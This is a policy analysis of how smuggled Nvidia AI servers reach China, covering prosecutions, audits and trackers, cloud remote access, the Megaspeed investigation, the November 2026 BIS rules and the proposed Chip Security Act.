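The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 before they left Taiwan. The head of Flying Tiger, who is wanted, allegedly took in more than $21.2 million from the 74, or about $290,000 each. Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people over the exports and a ninth over false invoices, which is why reports differ on the number. The main charges are breach of trust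 and forgery, and prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four of the nine, including the Nvidia manager. The most serious charge in the New York case carries up to 20 years.

Supermicro says that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. This is to the company's credit and suggests that its controls had improved, or at least that it had started checking.

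### Who gets caught

These cases are a poor sample of smuggling as a whole. American prosecutors mostly catch people who live in the United States or travel there. A dealer in Shenzhen who buys from a distributor in Jakarta is much less likely to appear in an American court. Large schemes also attract more attention than small ones.

Every case above involves a false statement about the buyer or the destination, but these cases may not be typical, because false statements are the easiest thing for prosecutors to prove. A reseller who asked no questions and kept no records may have sold just as many servers but would be much harder to convict.

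The cases also cannot show how often audits fail, because suspicious orders stopped by a check usually go unreported. The Thai case became public only because investigators obtained the defendants' messages. Supermicro appears in the New York, Singapore and Taiwan cases, which might mean that its controls were weak, that it sells a lot of Nvidia servers in Asia, or that investigators looked harder once they had found something. Dell appears less often, but that does not prove that its customers behave better.

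The cases show that staff at an integrator can have both the motive and the means to get a bad order approved, and in Taiwan staff at the designer allegedly did too. The New York and Taiwan cases have the most detailed public record of the sellers' controls, and in both, insiders allegedly got around them.

### Trackers in the crates

Some of the evidence investigators use doesn't depend on the seller. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in AI server shipments, but only in selected ones they thought likely to go to China. People in the server trade told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Supermicro, some on the boxes and others in the packaging or inside the servers. Dell said it knew of no such government programme.

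A tracker can work while a server is in transit and switched off, when the chip can't respond to a ping. It is also cheap, and a single one can expose a route that many other shipments have used. But it covers only one crate until its battery runs out, and smugglers know to look for it. In a case the Justice Department brought in California that same month, one alleged conspirator had told another to check servers carefully for trackers.

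The New York case suggests a subtler problem. Company-1's logistics firm allegedly moved the real servers into unmarked boxes, and the dummies later sat in Supermicro's boxes. A tracker in Supermicro's packaging would have correctly shown the box in a warehouse in Southeast Asia, but it would not have located the server. Putting the tracker inside the server avoids this problem unless someone opens the server and finds it.

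Secret trackers on a few suspicious shipments are more useful than trackers that integrators fit openly to every crate. Smugglers would leave the open trackers behind, so these would mostly show that honest customers had received their goods. A sales manager who was part of a scheme could warn the buyer about a secret tracker, so the authorities have good reason to tell very few people at the integrator. The integrator's main role in this tracking is to give investigators access to the crates.

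### Who should do the auditing

In 2024 Nvidia asked Dell and Supermicro to check on customers in Southeast Asia. The two integrators were well placed to do this because they had sold the servers and kept the serial numbers. The Information also reported that some smugglers had already passed Supermicro's inspections by putting copies of serial numbers on other machines. That report came about eight months before the August 2025 audit at which Company-1 allegedly showed Supermicro dummy servers, so Supermicro had public warning that a serial number label was weak evidence of a server's identity.

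An audit of this kind involves three conflicts of interest. The integrator loses a customer if the audit finds something. The employees who know the customer best are the ones who sold to it. And the customer controls the building, so it decides what the auditor sees and often when. An outside auditor would remove some of these conflicts, but only if neither the customer nor the sales staff helped choose or pay the auditor. Prosecutors say that Chang found a "friendly" auditor for Company-1, and hiring an accounting firm wouldn't prevent that from happening again.

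A better arrangement would divide the work of an audit. The integrator would supply its register of chip identities, the only one that links chips to servers and buyers. The designer would confirm which identities are genuine. BIS, or an auditor that BIS assigns, would pick the machines and request signatures from them. The auditor would also check the electricity supply with the utility rather than rely on the customer's lease. Falsifying such an audit would take help from several organisations, whereas the insiders in Taiwan allegedly needed one manager's false assurance.

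BIS could not afford to audit every sale, but it could start with orders that are large compared with the buyer's known data-centre capacity. Both Company-1 and Flying Tiger would have met that test before the first server shipped. Auditing a buyer of 40 chips would cost too much, so the integrator's judgement about the customer would still be the main safeguard.

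## Cloud resellers and data-centre operators

An integrator's involvement with a server mostly ends when the customer accepts delivery. The company that runs the server keeps it for years and is the only one in the supply chain that deals with the chip's users. Regulators and suppliers depend on that company for most of what they know about the users and much of what they know about the hardware.

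### Who can see the user

Several firms may share this tier. A colocation company, which rents out space and electricity as Chief Telecom does in the Taiwanese case, can see the racks and the power bill but usually knows nothing about the users. The cloud provider that keeps its servers there knows which account pays it, but if that account belongs to a reseller, only the reseller knows who is logging in.

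How much the provider can see also depends on what it rents out. With virtual machines, the provider's software sits between the customer and the chip and can record a lot. Customers who want hundreds of accelerators usually rent whole machines, an arrangement called bare metal, and run their own software on them. The provider can still measure power and network traffic, but it can't easily tell what the customer is computing.

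### How remote access gets round a chip ban

A remote user opens an account, uploads data, trains a model and downloads its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 500 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The user gets most of what it wanted from the chips without moving them, so every location check on the data centre finds nothing wrong.

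The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March, each carrying about 15 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. No chip went to China, and the export rules of the time generally allowed the rental.

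An upload limit or monitoring of traffic between Malaysia and China would have missed these engineers, but a check of the data centre's rental contract would have caught them, because someone had to sign for 300 servers.

By the time of Nvidia's Senate hearing in December 2026, both parties were complaining about Chinese developers using American chips remotely. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and called it unacceptable, according to Hendrix's transcript.

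### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

The cloud company Megaspeed is accused of both kinds of evasion, moving chips to China and renting them to Chinese customers. Alice Huang founded it in Singapore in 2023. According to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in Free Malaysia Today, Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. A four-day-old company has no tenants or accounts to examine, so Nvidia must have judged the people behind it and their plans.

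The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and that American officials were looking into whether it helped Chinese companies get round export controls. Bloomberg later put Megaspeed's imports at 136,000 GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's staff had seen far fewer GPUs when they visited Megaspeed's sites. Press reports also described Chinese companies as Megaspeed's customers.

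The gap between the two counts is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the missing GPUs went to China. Some may have been in boxes, at sites Nvidia did not visit, or with a lawful buyer. Electricity use would also have been a good check. The 136,000 accelerators would need roughly 200 to 270 megawatts, and there are few places in South-East Asia where one tenant could take that much power without the utility knowing. Rental income would have been another check, since a fleet that size would earn about $2.4 billion in a year of constant use at $2 an hour per GPU. An operator earning a small fraction of that either has many idle GPUs or doesn't have the GPUs at all.

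### The investigations

The US government began investigating Megaspeed well before the press did. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

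Jensen Huang said Nvidia decided not to sell to Megaspeed because the customer seemed reluctant about inspections. That may well be true, but by then the government had already asked Nvidia about Megaspeed by name, so it is hard to credit Nvidia's own checks with finding the problem.

Nvidia's list applied only to Nvidia, and other firms reportedly went on supplying Megaspeed. In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that anyone now needs a licence to supply them with any item subject to US export rules, and that BIS will presume against granting one. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that a diversion had occurred. The listing came seventeen months after the BIS visit, about half the working life that O'Gara and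 colleagues assume for an accelerator.

In a separate investigation, Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia has also stepped up its inquiries.

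The Business Times (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reports that equipment at a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators that is one of Nvidia's newest and most powerful products. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. The Chinese company that had pledged the rack as security for a loan describes its ties with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

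The rack is mainly evidence that Nvidia's newest and bulkiest systems can still reach China. It is weaker evidence against Megaspeed than the headlines suggest, because GB300 racks began reaching customers around the middle of 2025, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Alice Huang left Megaspeed that August.

### What Megaspeed and Nvidia have answered

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in November 2026 that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". It has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit's value depends largely on who does it and how. Counting serial numbers would prove little, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case. If the chips sent signed and timed replies, the auditor could account for those that responded and then ask where the rest were.

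In October 2025 Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites, seen a small commercial cloud, and found no reason to believe the company was diverting chips. By then Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list for four months. A customer can show visitors a small operation while buying many chips, and Nvidia could have compared what it saw with the sales records of at least its own direct customers.

Jensen Huang similarly told two House committees in a written statement on 1 December 2026 that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). Two days later he insisted to senators, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*), but he admitted he should have been more careful (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia faces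 even more heat after Jensen Huang's rocky Senate hearing*). The Supermicro indictment, which alleges diversion on Megaspeed's behalf, came five days after the Senate hearing, so Huang could not have been responding to it.

Stanciuc notes that he also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang for the first time in the December statement. Some American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the claim, and Reuters has been unable to verify it. He wrote that he had not believed she was a spy and had never received a government briefing about her. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego objected that spies influence their targets as well as gather information, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, from the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026). The relationship is a problem for export enforcement even if she was not a spy, because a customer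 close to the head of a supplier may get an easier hearing, and the staff who would have to refuse that customer work for that person.

### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Its rule requires a licence to supply accelerators to a data centre that the exporter knows will rent "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule does not require a licence for the rental itself.

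Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer it when a firm has deliberately avoided finding out. A server maker therefore takes a risk if it sells 5,000 accelerators to a neocloud without ever asking who the tenants are.

Morrison Foerster notes that when a data centre crosses the threshold later, even a holder who had no part in the original export must get a licence. A neocloud therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying second-hand. Nor can it do so by buying chips inside foreign-made equipment, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

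The threshold of 12 million points, or about 750 H100s, applies to computing speed regardless of how long the chips are rented, so a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds it but one that rents 700 for two years does not. If the Malaysian servers in the Wall Street Journal's report held eight H100-class chips each, they would have totalled about three times the threshold.

A smaller rental can still produce a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800, which is as fast as the H100 on the regulators' measure. 750 of these chips would take about five months to complete that run. Today's frontier models need far more computing, so the threshold mostly constrains companies trying to catch up with the leaders, and does less to limit those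 content to stay a generation or two behind.

The total covers one data centre, or several that a network joins so that they share resources and work as a unified whole. Separate sites count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated clouds without putting any operator over the limit. No single operator could see the company's total. Someone with all five sets of customer records could, but nobody has them at present.

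The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a neocloud in Johor rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and another 600 to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to the same Chinese company. The company then has access to 1,300 H100s, well over the threshold, but the neocloud's own records show only 700 rented to a Chinese company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. The exemption seems sensible because Chinese retailers and social networks run many such systems abroad. But the same accelerator can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its tenant is doing, and it usually doesn't when the tenant rents bare-metal servers.

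BIS also can't easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysia's agreement. Perhaps for that reason, the rule includes a warning that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

### How an operator shows that it complies

BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. In practice a careful operator would need to keep four things on file:

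1. The ultimate parent company of each large customer, with evidence of who owns it.
2. The number and type of accelerators each customer can use at once, converted into points.
3. Which of its sites are linked.
4. For a reseller, the names of the reseller's own customers and how much each can use.

The first item is the hardest because a front company can be registered in Singapore, with a local director and bank account, and still be spending a Chinese company's money. It would pass identity checks that require only a name, an address and a means of payment. In January 2024, BIS proposed roughly this kind of check for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The checks would help catch customers using false names, but not a front company using its real name.

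Checking only large customers makes the job more manageable. At $2 an hour per chip, a customer at the threshold would pay about $13 million a year. Even a big cloud provider has a limited number of such accounts, and most have a sales representative. It isn't unreasonable to ask each of these customers who owns the company and where the money comes from. Checking every small customer, such as a student with a credit card, would cost far more and catch very little.

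Operators that had Chinese tenants before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so whether they meet the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications. Some may hesitate to apply because they would have to describe their earlier deployments to BIS, and Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes contestable assertions about whether such deployments were legal.

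Losing future exports is a real threat to a neocloud that needs next year's chips, but much less of one to a neocloud that bought everything it wanted in 2025.

The rule covers exports and transfers abroad. When a Chinese company rents from a data centre in Virginia, neither occurs, so the rental appears to fall outside the requirement.

### The conditions on H200 sales to China

Under the January 2026 policy for sales to China itself, an exporter seeking case-by-case review must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures its building. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS authorises it. BIS says it will routinely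 confirm the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

The condition on weights is unusual because it concerns what leaves the data centre instead of who gets access. It is also nearly unenforceable once the chips have arrived, because anyone with access to the weights can copy the file without leaving a trace on the accelerator. The exporter relies on the Chinese buyer for information about compliance, so an American company ends up vouching for a foreign cloud's conduct for years after the sale.

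In January BIS kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but in November it promised case-by-case review for data centres that rent to them. Oddly, a Chinese company that wants H200s in Malaysia now has better prospects, on paper, as a tenant than as an owner. That may be deliberate, since an operator can cut off a tenant but a seller can't take back a chip. However, it relies heavily on the operator.

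### What this tier could run, and who could defeat it

Four kinds of feature suit this tier. The operator can let its chips answer location pings, or run a reporting tool such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. It can also keep usage records, leave seals in place for an inspector to check, and identify its customers.

How well each one works depends on who is lying.

| Who is dishonest | Location reports | Usage records | Seals checked on visits | Customer identity checks |
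|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Work, with some false alarms | Accurate | Work, if technicians reseal after repairs | Work |
| The tenant | Work | Right amounts, wrong name | Work | Depend on tracing the owners |
| A reseller between operator and user | Work | Right total, no users | Work | Stop at the reseller |
| The operator's staff | Mostly work | Staff can edit them | Depend on who guards the room | Staff can wave a friend through |
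| The operator itself | Show missing chips only if an outsider keeps the list | Unreliable | Depend on surprise visits | Worthless |

The last row is the one that matters for smuggling. Features that the operator runs itself add almost no protection against a front company, which will fabricate customer records and show inspectors only the rooms that have machines in them.

Others hold the remaining evidence. The chip lists, timed replies and power records that would test an integrator's customer would also test a cloud company. Tenants' payments pass through a bank, and an investigator can call the tenants. A front company can fake this evidence too, but it would have to use real electricity or move real money in a circle every month. That would reduce its markup, whereas a forged lease costs almost nothing.

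Lenders could also help. Neoclouds often borrow against their GPUs, and the rack in Shanghai had been pledged for a loan. A lender wants to know where its collateral is and whether the borrower has sold it, and BIS wants to know nearly the same things. Lenders could protect their own money by making signed location reports a condition of the loan, though they would have no reason to care who the tenants were.

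If a barred company is renting chips that have stayed where they should, pings, seals and power bills will all look normal, because the data centre is full and busy. Only usage records could show who is renting the chips, and the operator writes those records. An operator that knowingly serves a barred customer can enter a different name.

Hardware could improve the records a little. A chip that signed a running count of its use would let an auditor compare total hours with total billing, so an operator couldn't hide a large tenant by leaving it out of the records. Such metering still needs research, and it would show hours of use but not who the customer was. To identify customers, an auditor would have to pick some of the largest accounts at random and trace their ownership and payments using sources outside the operator's files.

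A dishonest operator whose tenant is loyal to it is the hardest case in the supply chain for hardware governance features to handle. Enforcement in this case looks more like a tax investigation or a bank's anti-money-laundering checks, and depends on tip-offs, intelligence and former employees.

### Large American clouds and small new ones

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others buy more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products by revenue. They sell many other services that depend on American goodwill and on foreign governments' trust, so they have little reason to take much risk for a Chinese tenant worth $13 million a year. They also have compliance departments, long histories and buildings that would be hard to fake. The expensive features add the least for these companies, because a location check on chips in a Microsoft data centre will nearly always confirm what Microsoft has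 already told the regulator.

Large cloud providers are easier to deceive than to corrupt. Reuters reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or AI services through the cloud, according to public tender documents. Some named Amazon's cloud as the source but bought access through Chinese intermediaries. The purchases were legal and the amounts were small. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about $28,000 to use servers with A100s and H100s. But the purchases show that even the best-run clouds have a reseller problem, and that a provider with millions of accounts can have users it knows nothing about.

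Even the largest clouds' purchases are not simple to trace, because some pass through intermediaries, as Epoch AI notes. Unlike other buyers, though, these companies can be asked about their purchases and will still be in business if their answers prove wrong.

Some neoclouds are large public companies with audited accounts. Many of the rest are honest firms with a few hundred servers, one or two major tenants and nobody responsible for export compliance. Losing a tenant that rents a third of its servers could bankrupt such a firm, so it has a strong reason not to ask that tenant awkward questions, even if it never intended to break a rule. Other neoclouds are fronts, and a front that is only days old looks much like a legitimate start-up of the same age on paper.

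BIS distinguishes between companies by nationality, exempting American-headquartered companies in the five high-risk countries as long as the exporter reports its transactions. This lets the big cloud companies keep building and spares BIS thousands of applications that it would have approved. But the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to its honesty, and several of the prosecutions over smuggled servers involve small companies in Texas, Florida and California. Still, an American address puts a company's owners within reach of American courts, which BIS cannot count on with a firm in Johor.

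The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also sort operators by vetting their data centres. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive controlled chips without a new licence for each shipment. That suits an established operator with a building to inspect and something to lose. A staged version would make more sense for a newcomer, which could buy 500 accelerators, show through signed replies, a power bill and a real tenant that they were running where it said, and only then buy the next 5,000. Megaspeed would have found this fairly easy if the GPUs were there, and difficult otherwise.

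## What the law asks of each tier, and the objections

American export rules put duties on foundries, exporters and data-centre operators, but they don't require accelerators to have hardware governance features. The Chip Security Act would require them. Its sponsors want every exported advanced accelerator to come with some way of showing whether it has reached a forbidden country. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, so it could become law within weeks.

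### How the bill got into the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later with three other Republicans and four Democrats, according to the U.S. Congress record.

The original bill gave the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, 180 days to require location checks. An amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published in August extended the deadline to a year, and the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 kept the one-year deadline. Rehman assumes that chip industry lobbying caused the change.

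In late June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a separate version by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*).

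By mid-July the senators managing that bill planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills aimed at China, according to a press report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). One of the two, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

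Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. He approved it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Scott had never before signalled support for the three bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

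When Faisal wrote on 4 December, leaders had not released the combined package, so neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that might stall alone has a better chance as part of that bill. But negotiators can still drop or reword a provision. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to strip a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill.

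Huizenga's June text is the latest published wording, and the details below come from it. The final version may differ.

### Which products, and whose duty

The Act would cover accelerators, computers that contain them and similar products on the export control list, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It would not cover ordinary processors or network switches. The data-centre condition would exempt gaming cards, which leaves a gap because workshops have reportedly rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data centres.

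Commerce would apply the requirement whenever someone exports a product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A breach would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main American export law. In practice the duty would therefore fall on the exporter, which might be Nvidia, Supermicro or a distributor in Singapore. The August 2025 amendment was more explicit about who must notify BIS, assigning that duty to export licence holders. Under the June text, Commerce would consult the public about which "categories of persons" must comply, then decide in its regulations.

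An exporter would not have to build anything. A distributor in Singapore can't write firmware for an Nvidia chip, so it would have to use Nvidia's software or pay for inspections. If Nvidia offered no software, every company that exports its chips would depend on inspectors. Nvidia would have a strong commercial reason to supply the software, but the text does not require a designer to do so unless the designer is also the exporter.

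Foundries are explicitly exempt unless they also design the chip. Commerce could still require information from anyone involved in a product's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. TSMC would not have to add a feature, but Commerce could probably ask it how many working chips it had delivered, which would let officials check a designer's count.

The Act also would not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would have put no duty on the sellers in the Texas and Florida cases, who thought their buyers were domestic.

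### Four ways to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds of "chip security mechanism", and Commerce would decide which ones to accept from whom.

| Method | What it involves | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Someone periodically counts the chips at the approved destination | Auditor and data-centre operator |
| Company attestation | A US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips | Operator |
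| Ping-based check | Trusted landmark servers time the chips' replies, using secure software or firmware | Designer and whoever runs the servers |
| Anything else | Any method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip is not in a forbidden country | Depends on the method |

The attestation here is a statement by a company, not the signed statement that a chip generates about itself. Commerce could accept it from an American company only after deciding that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That suits Microsoft or Amazon, which run their own buildings. It would be a poor choice for a small neocloud, because export enforcement has already relied too much on statements from front companies.

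Commerce could also vary the method by region and by company. For example, it could accept a yearly statement from Microsoft in Ireland but require weekly pings from a new neocloud in Johor. This would put the strictest checks where diversion is most likely, but Commerce would have to resist lobbying from companies that wanted the easier method.

Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move hardware before the auditor arrives, so she argues for random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Even a surprise visit would need to test the machines as well as count them, given the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro-linked case. The word "inventories" is even vaguer. Commerce could define both terms more strictly in its regulations and use CSET's four criteria as a test.

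The text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Offline licensing would fall under the first exclusion, because an unlicensed chip slows or stops. Lawyers may argue over whether Commerce could still require these stronger features, since a law that doesn't direct an agency to do something hasn't necessarily forbidden it, and the same passage preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

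### Reports and deadlines

A failed check on a chip helps enforcement only if someone reports it to BIS. The original bill required exporters to notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its mechanism. A missing reply from a chip would probably not have counted, because it doesn't show where the chip is. The March 2026 version has a much better reporting rule. Companies would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time to check or repair it, so both slow and missing replies would count.

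The June text keeps that trigger, but under it Commerce "may" include the reporting requirement in its final rule, whereas the March text made it mandatory. A register of every exported chip, with its location and current user, is also optional. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory, and she is probably right, since location checks depend on one.

The dates below assume, for illustration, that the president signs the bill on 20 December 2026.

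| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms, their costs and a plan | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Final rule takes shape and exported chips need a mechanism | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years, then yearly for three years | 20 December 2028 for the first |
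| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms after the first assessment | 2 more years | 20 December 2030 |

Under the schedule, Commerce could spend nine months on the proposal and then have only 95 days to collect comments, revise the text and publish a final rule. If smuggling continued at the rate in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025, about 230,000 more chips would reach China in the year before the requirement began. Commerce could also act before these deadlines.

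The requirement would apply to a chip when it crossed a border or changed hands abroad, so a chip already running in a Malaysian data centre would not be covered until then. Pings need only software, so Commerce could ask owners of installed chips to add them, but an owner with no plans to sell would have little reason to agree.

### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. All but Brazil have come up in the smuggling cases, although BIS cites a risk of diversion in Brazil too.

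Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement covers transfers within those countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian distributor that sells servers to a Malaysian neocloud therefore needs permission from the US government. Resellers could previously sell hardware with just an invoice and an end-user statement. BIS can now examine the buyer in each sale, but only if the reseller requests permission.

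The exemption for American-headquartered buyers also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. The reports sellers must file on these exempt transactions would give BIS part of a register without any new law. The rule also gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive, subject to conditions.

BIS already attaches conditions to licences, so it could make each approval depend on whether the chips in the last shipment respond to pings, without waiting for the Chip Security Act. However, when licensing is by country, smugglers can switch to a country that isn't on the list. Eight of the Taiwanese servers allegedly travelled through Japan and Hong Kong.

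### A laboratory between the seller and China

The January 2026 rule on sales of the H200 and similar chips to China adds an independent testing laboratory to the supply chain. Before each shipment leaves the United States, the lab has to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the lab measures processing performance, memory speed and capacity, and the speed of connections to other chips. The exporter sends the lab's certificate to BIS.

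The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, test there, and have no stake in the seller or the buyer. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time, for any reason, and the exporter then has to find another before it can use the easier licensing policy. Exports from other countries don't qualify for that policy, so chips TSMC makes in Taiwan have to be shipped to the United States for testing before they can go to China.

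The exporter pays the lab, which gives the lab some reason to be lenient. If BIS checks some results itself, the lab's risk of losing its status should outweigh that incentive.

The test measures speed, so it would catch an exporter that shipped something more powerful than its licence allowed, but it doesn't show where a chip goes next or who uses it. The lab may also test a sample it picks from a batch. If someone slipped 20 faster chips into a batch of 10,000, a sample of 50 would have about one chance in ten of including any of them. Sampling works for catching a whole product line that doesn't match its description, which is the more likely problem.

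A lab could do more at this point, because it is independent, has the chips, and is subject to American courts. BIS could ask it to record the cryptographic identity of every chip in a shipment. The lab would have to power up all of the chips instead of a sample, but BIS would get a list that neither the designer nor the buyer had written. So far the arrangement has had little use. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

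Together, the rules in force and the June text would divide the work as follows.

| Tier | What the rules require now | What the Act could add |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Show that a chip is below the limits, or get a licence to export it | Software for pings, if it wants exporters to have that option |
| Foundry and packaging house | Presume that advanced logic chips are controlled | Production records on request; no mechanism from foundries |
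| Testing laboratory | Check H200-class shipments to China | Nothing specific |
| Server integrator or reseller | Get licences for controlled exports and transfers | Ensure that each exported product has a mechanism; perhaps report failures |
| Data-centre operator | Have a licence if large rentals to Chinese companies cross the threshold | Admit auditors, sign attestations or keep chips connected |

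### The case for the Act

The sponsors mainly argue that export controls do little good if chips can disappear after a lawful sale. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, told the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill in March of that year, argued that it would make existing controls more effective and smuggling harder.

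Supporters also say that better checks would allow more exports. The Senate bill suggested that security mechanisms could permit more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June text would require Commerce to consider recommending such changes in its report to Congress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same case at more length in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, arguing that without location checks, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and generous approvals that smugglers can exploit.

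The November rule supports that argument. BIS required licences in five countries where it thought diversion was likely, so honest Malaysian companies now wait for approval along with front companies. A reliable check could let BIS relax that requirement for companies whose chips pass. But the June text does not commit BIS to doing so, and designers have waited for such a reward since 2023.

Some supporters have a financial interest in the Act. Commerce could approve shipment trackers or inventory services under the open-ended fourth method, which would bring customers to the companies that sell them. Those companies' praise for the bill is therefore weak evidence that it would work, though this doesn't mean their products are bad.

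### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The chip industry's objections have changed less than the bill itself. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reports that they wanted a comprehensive review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill again, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

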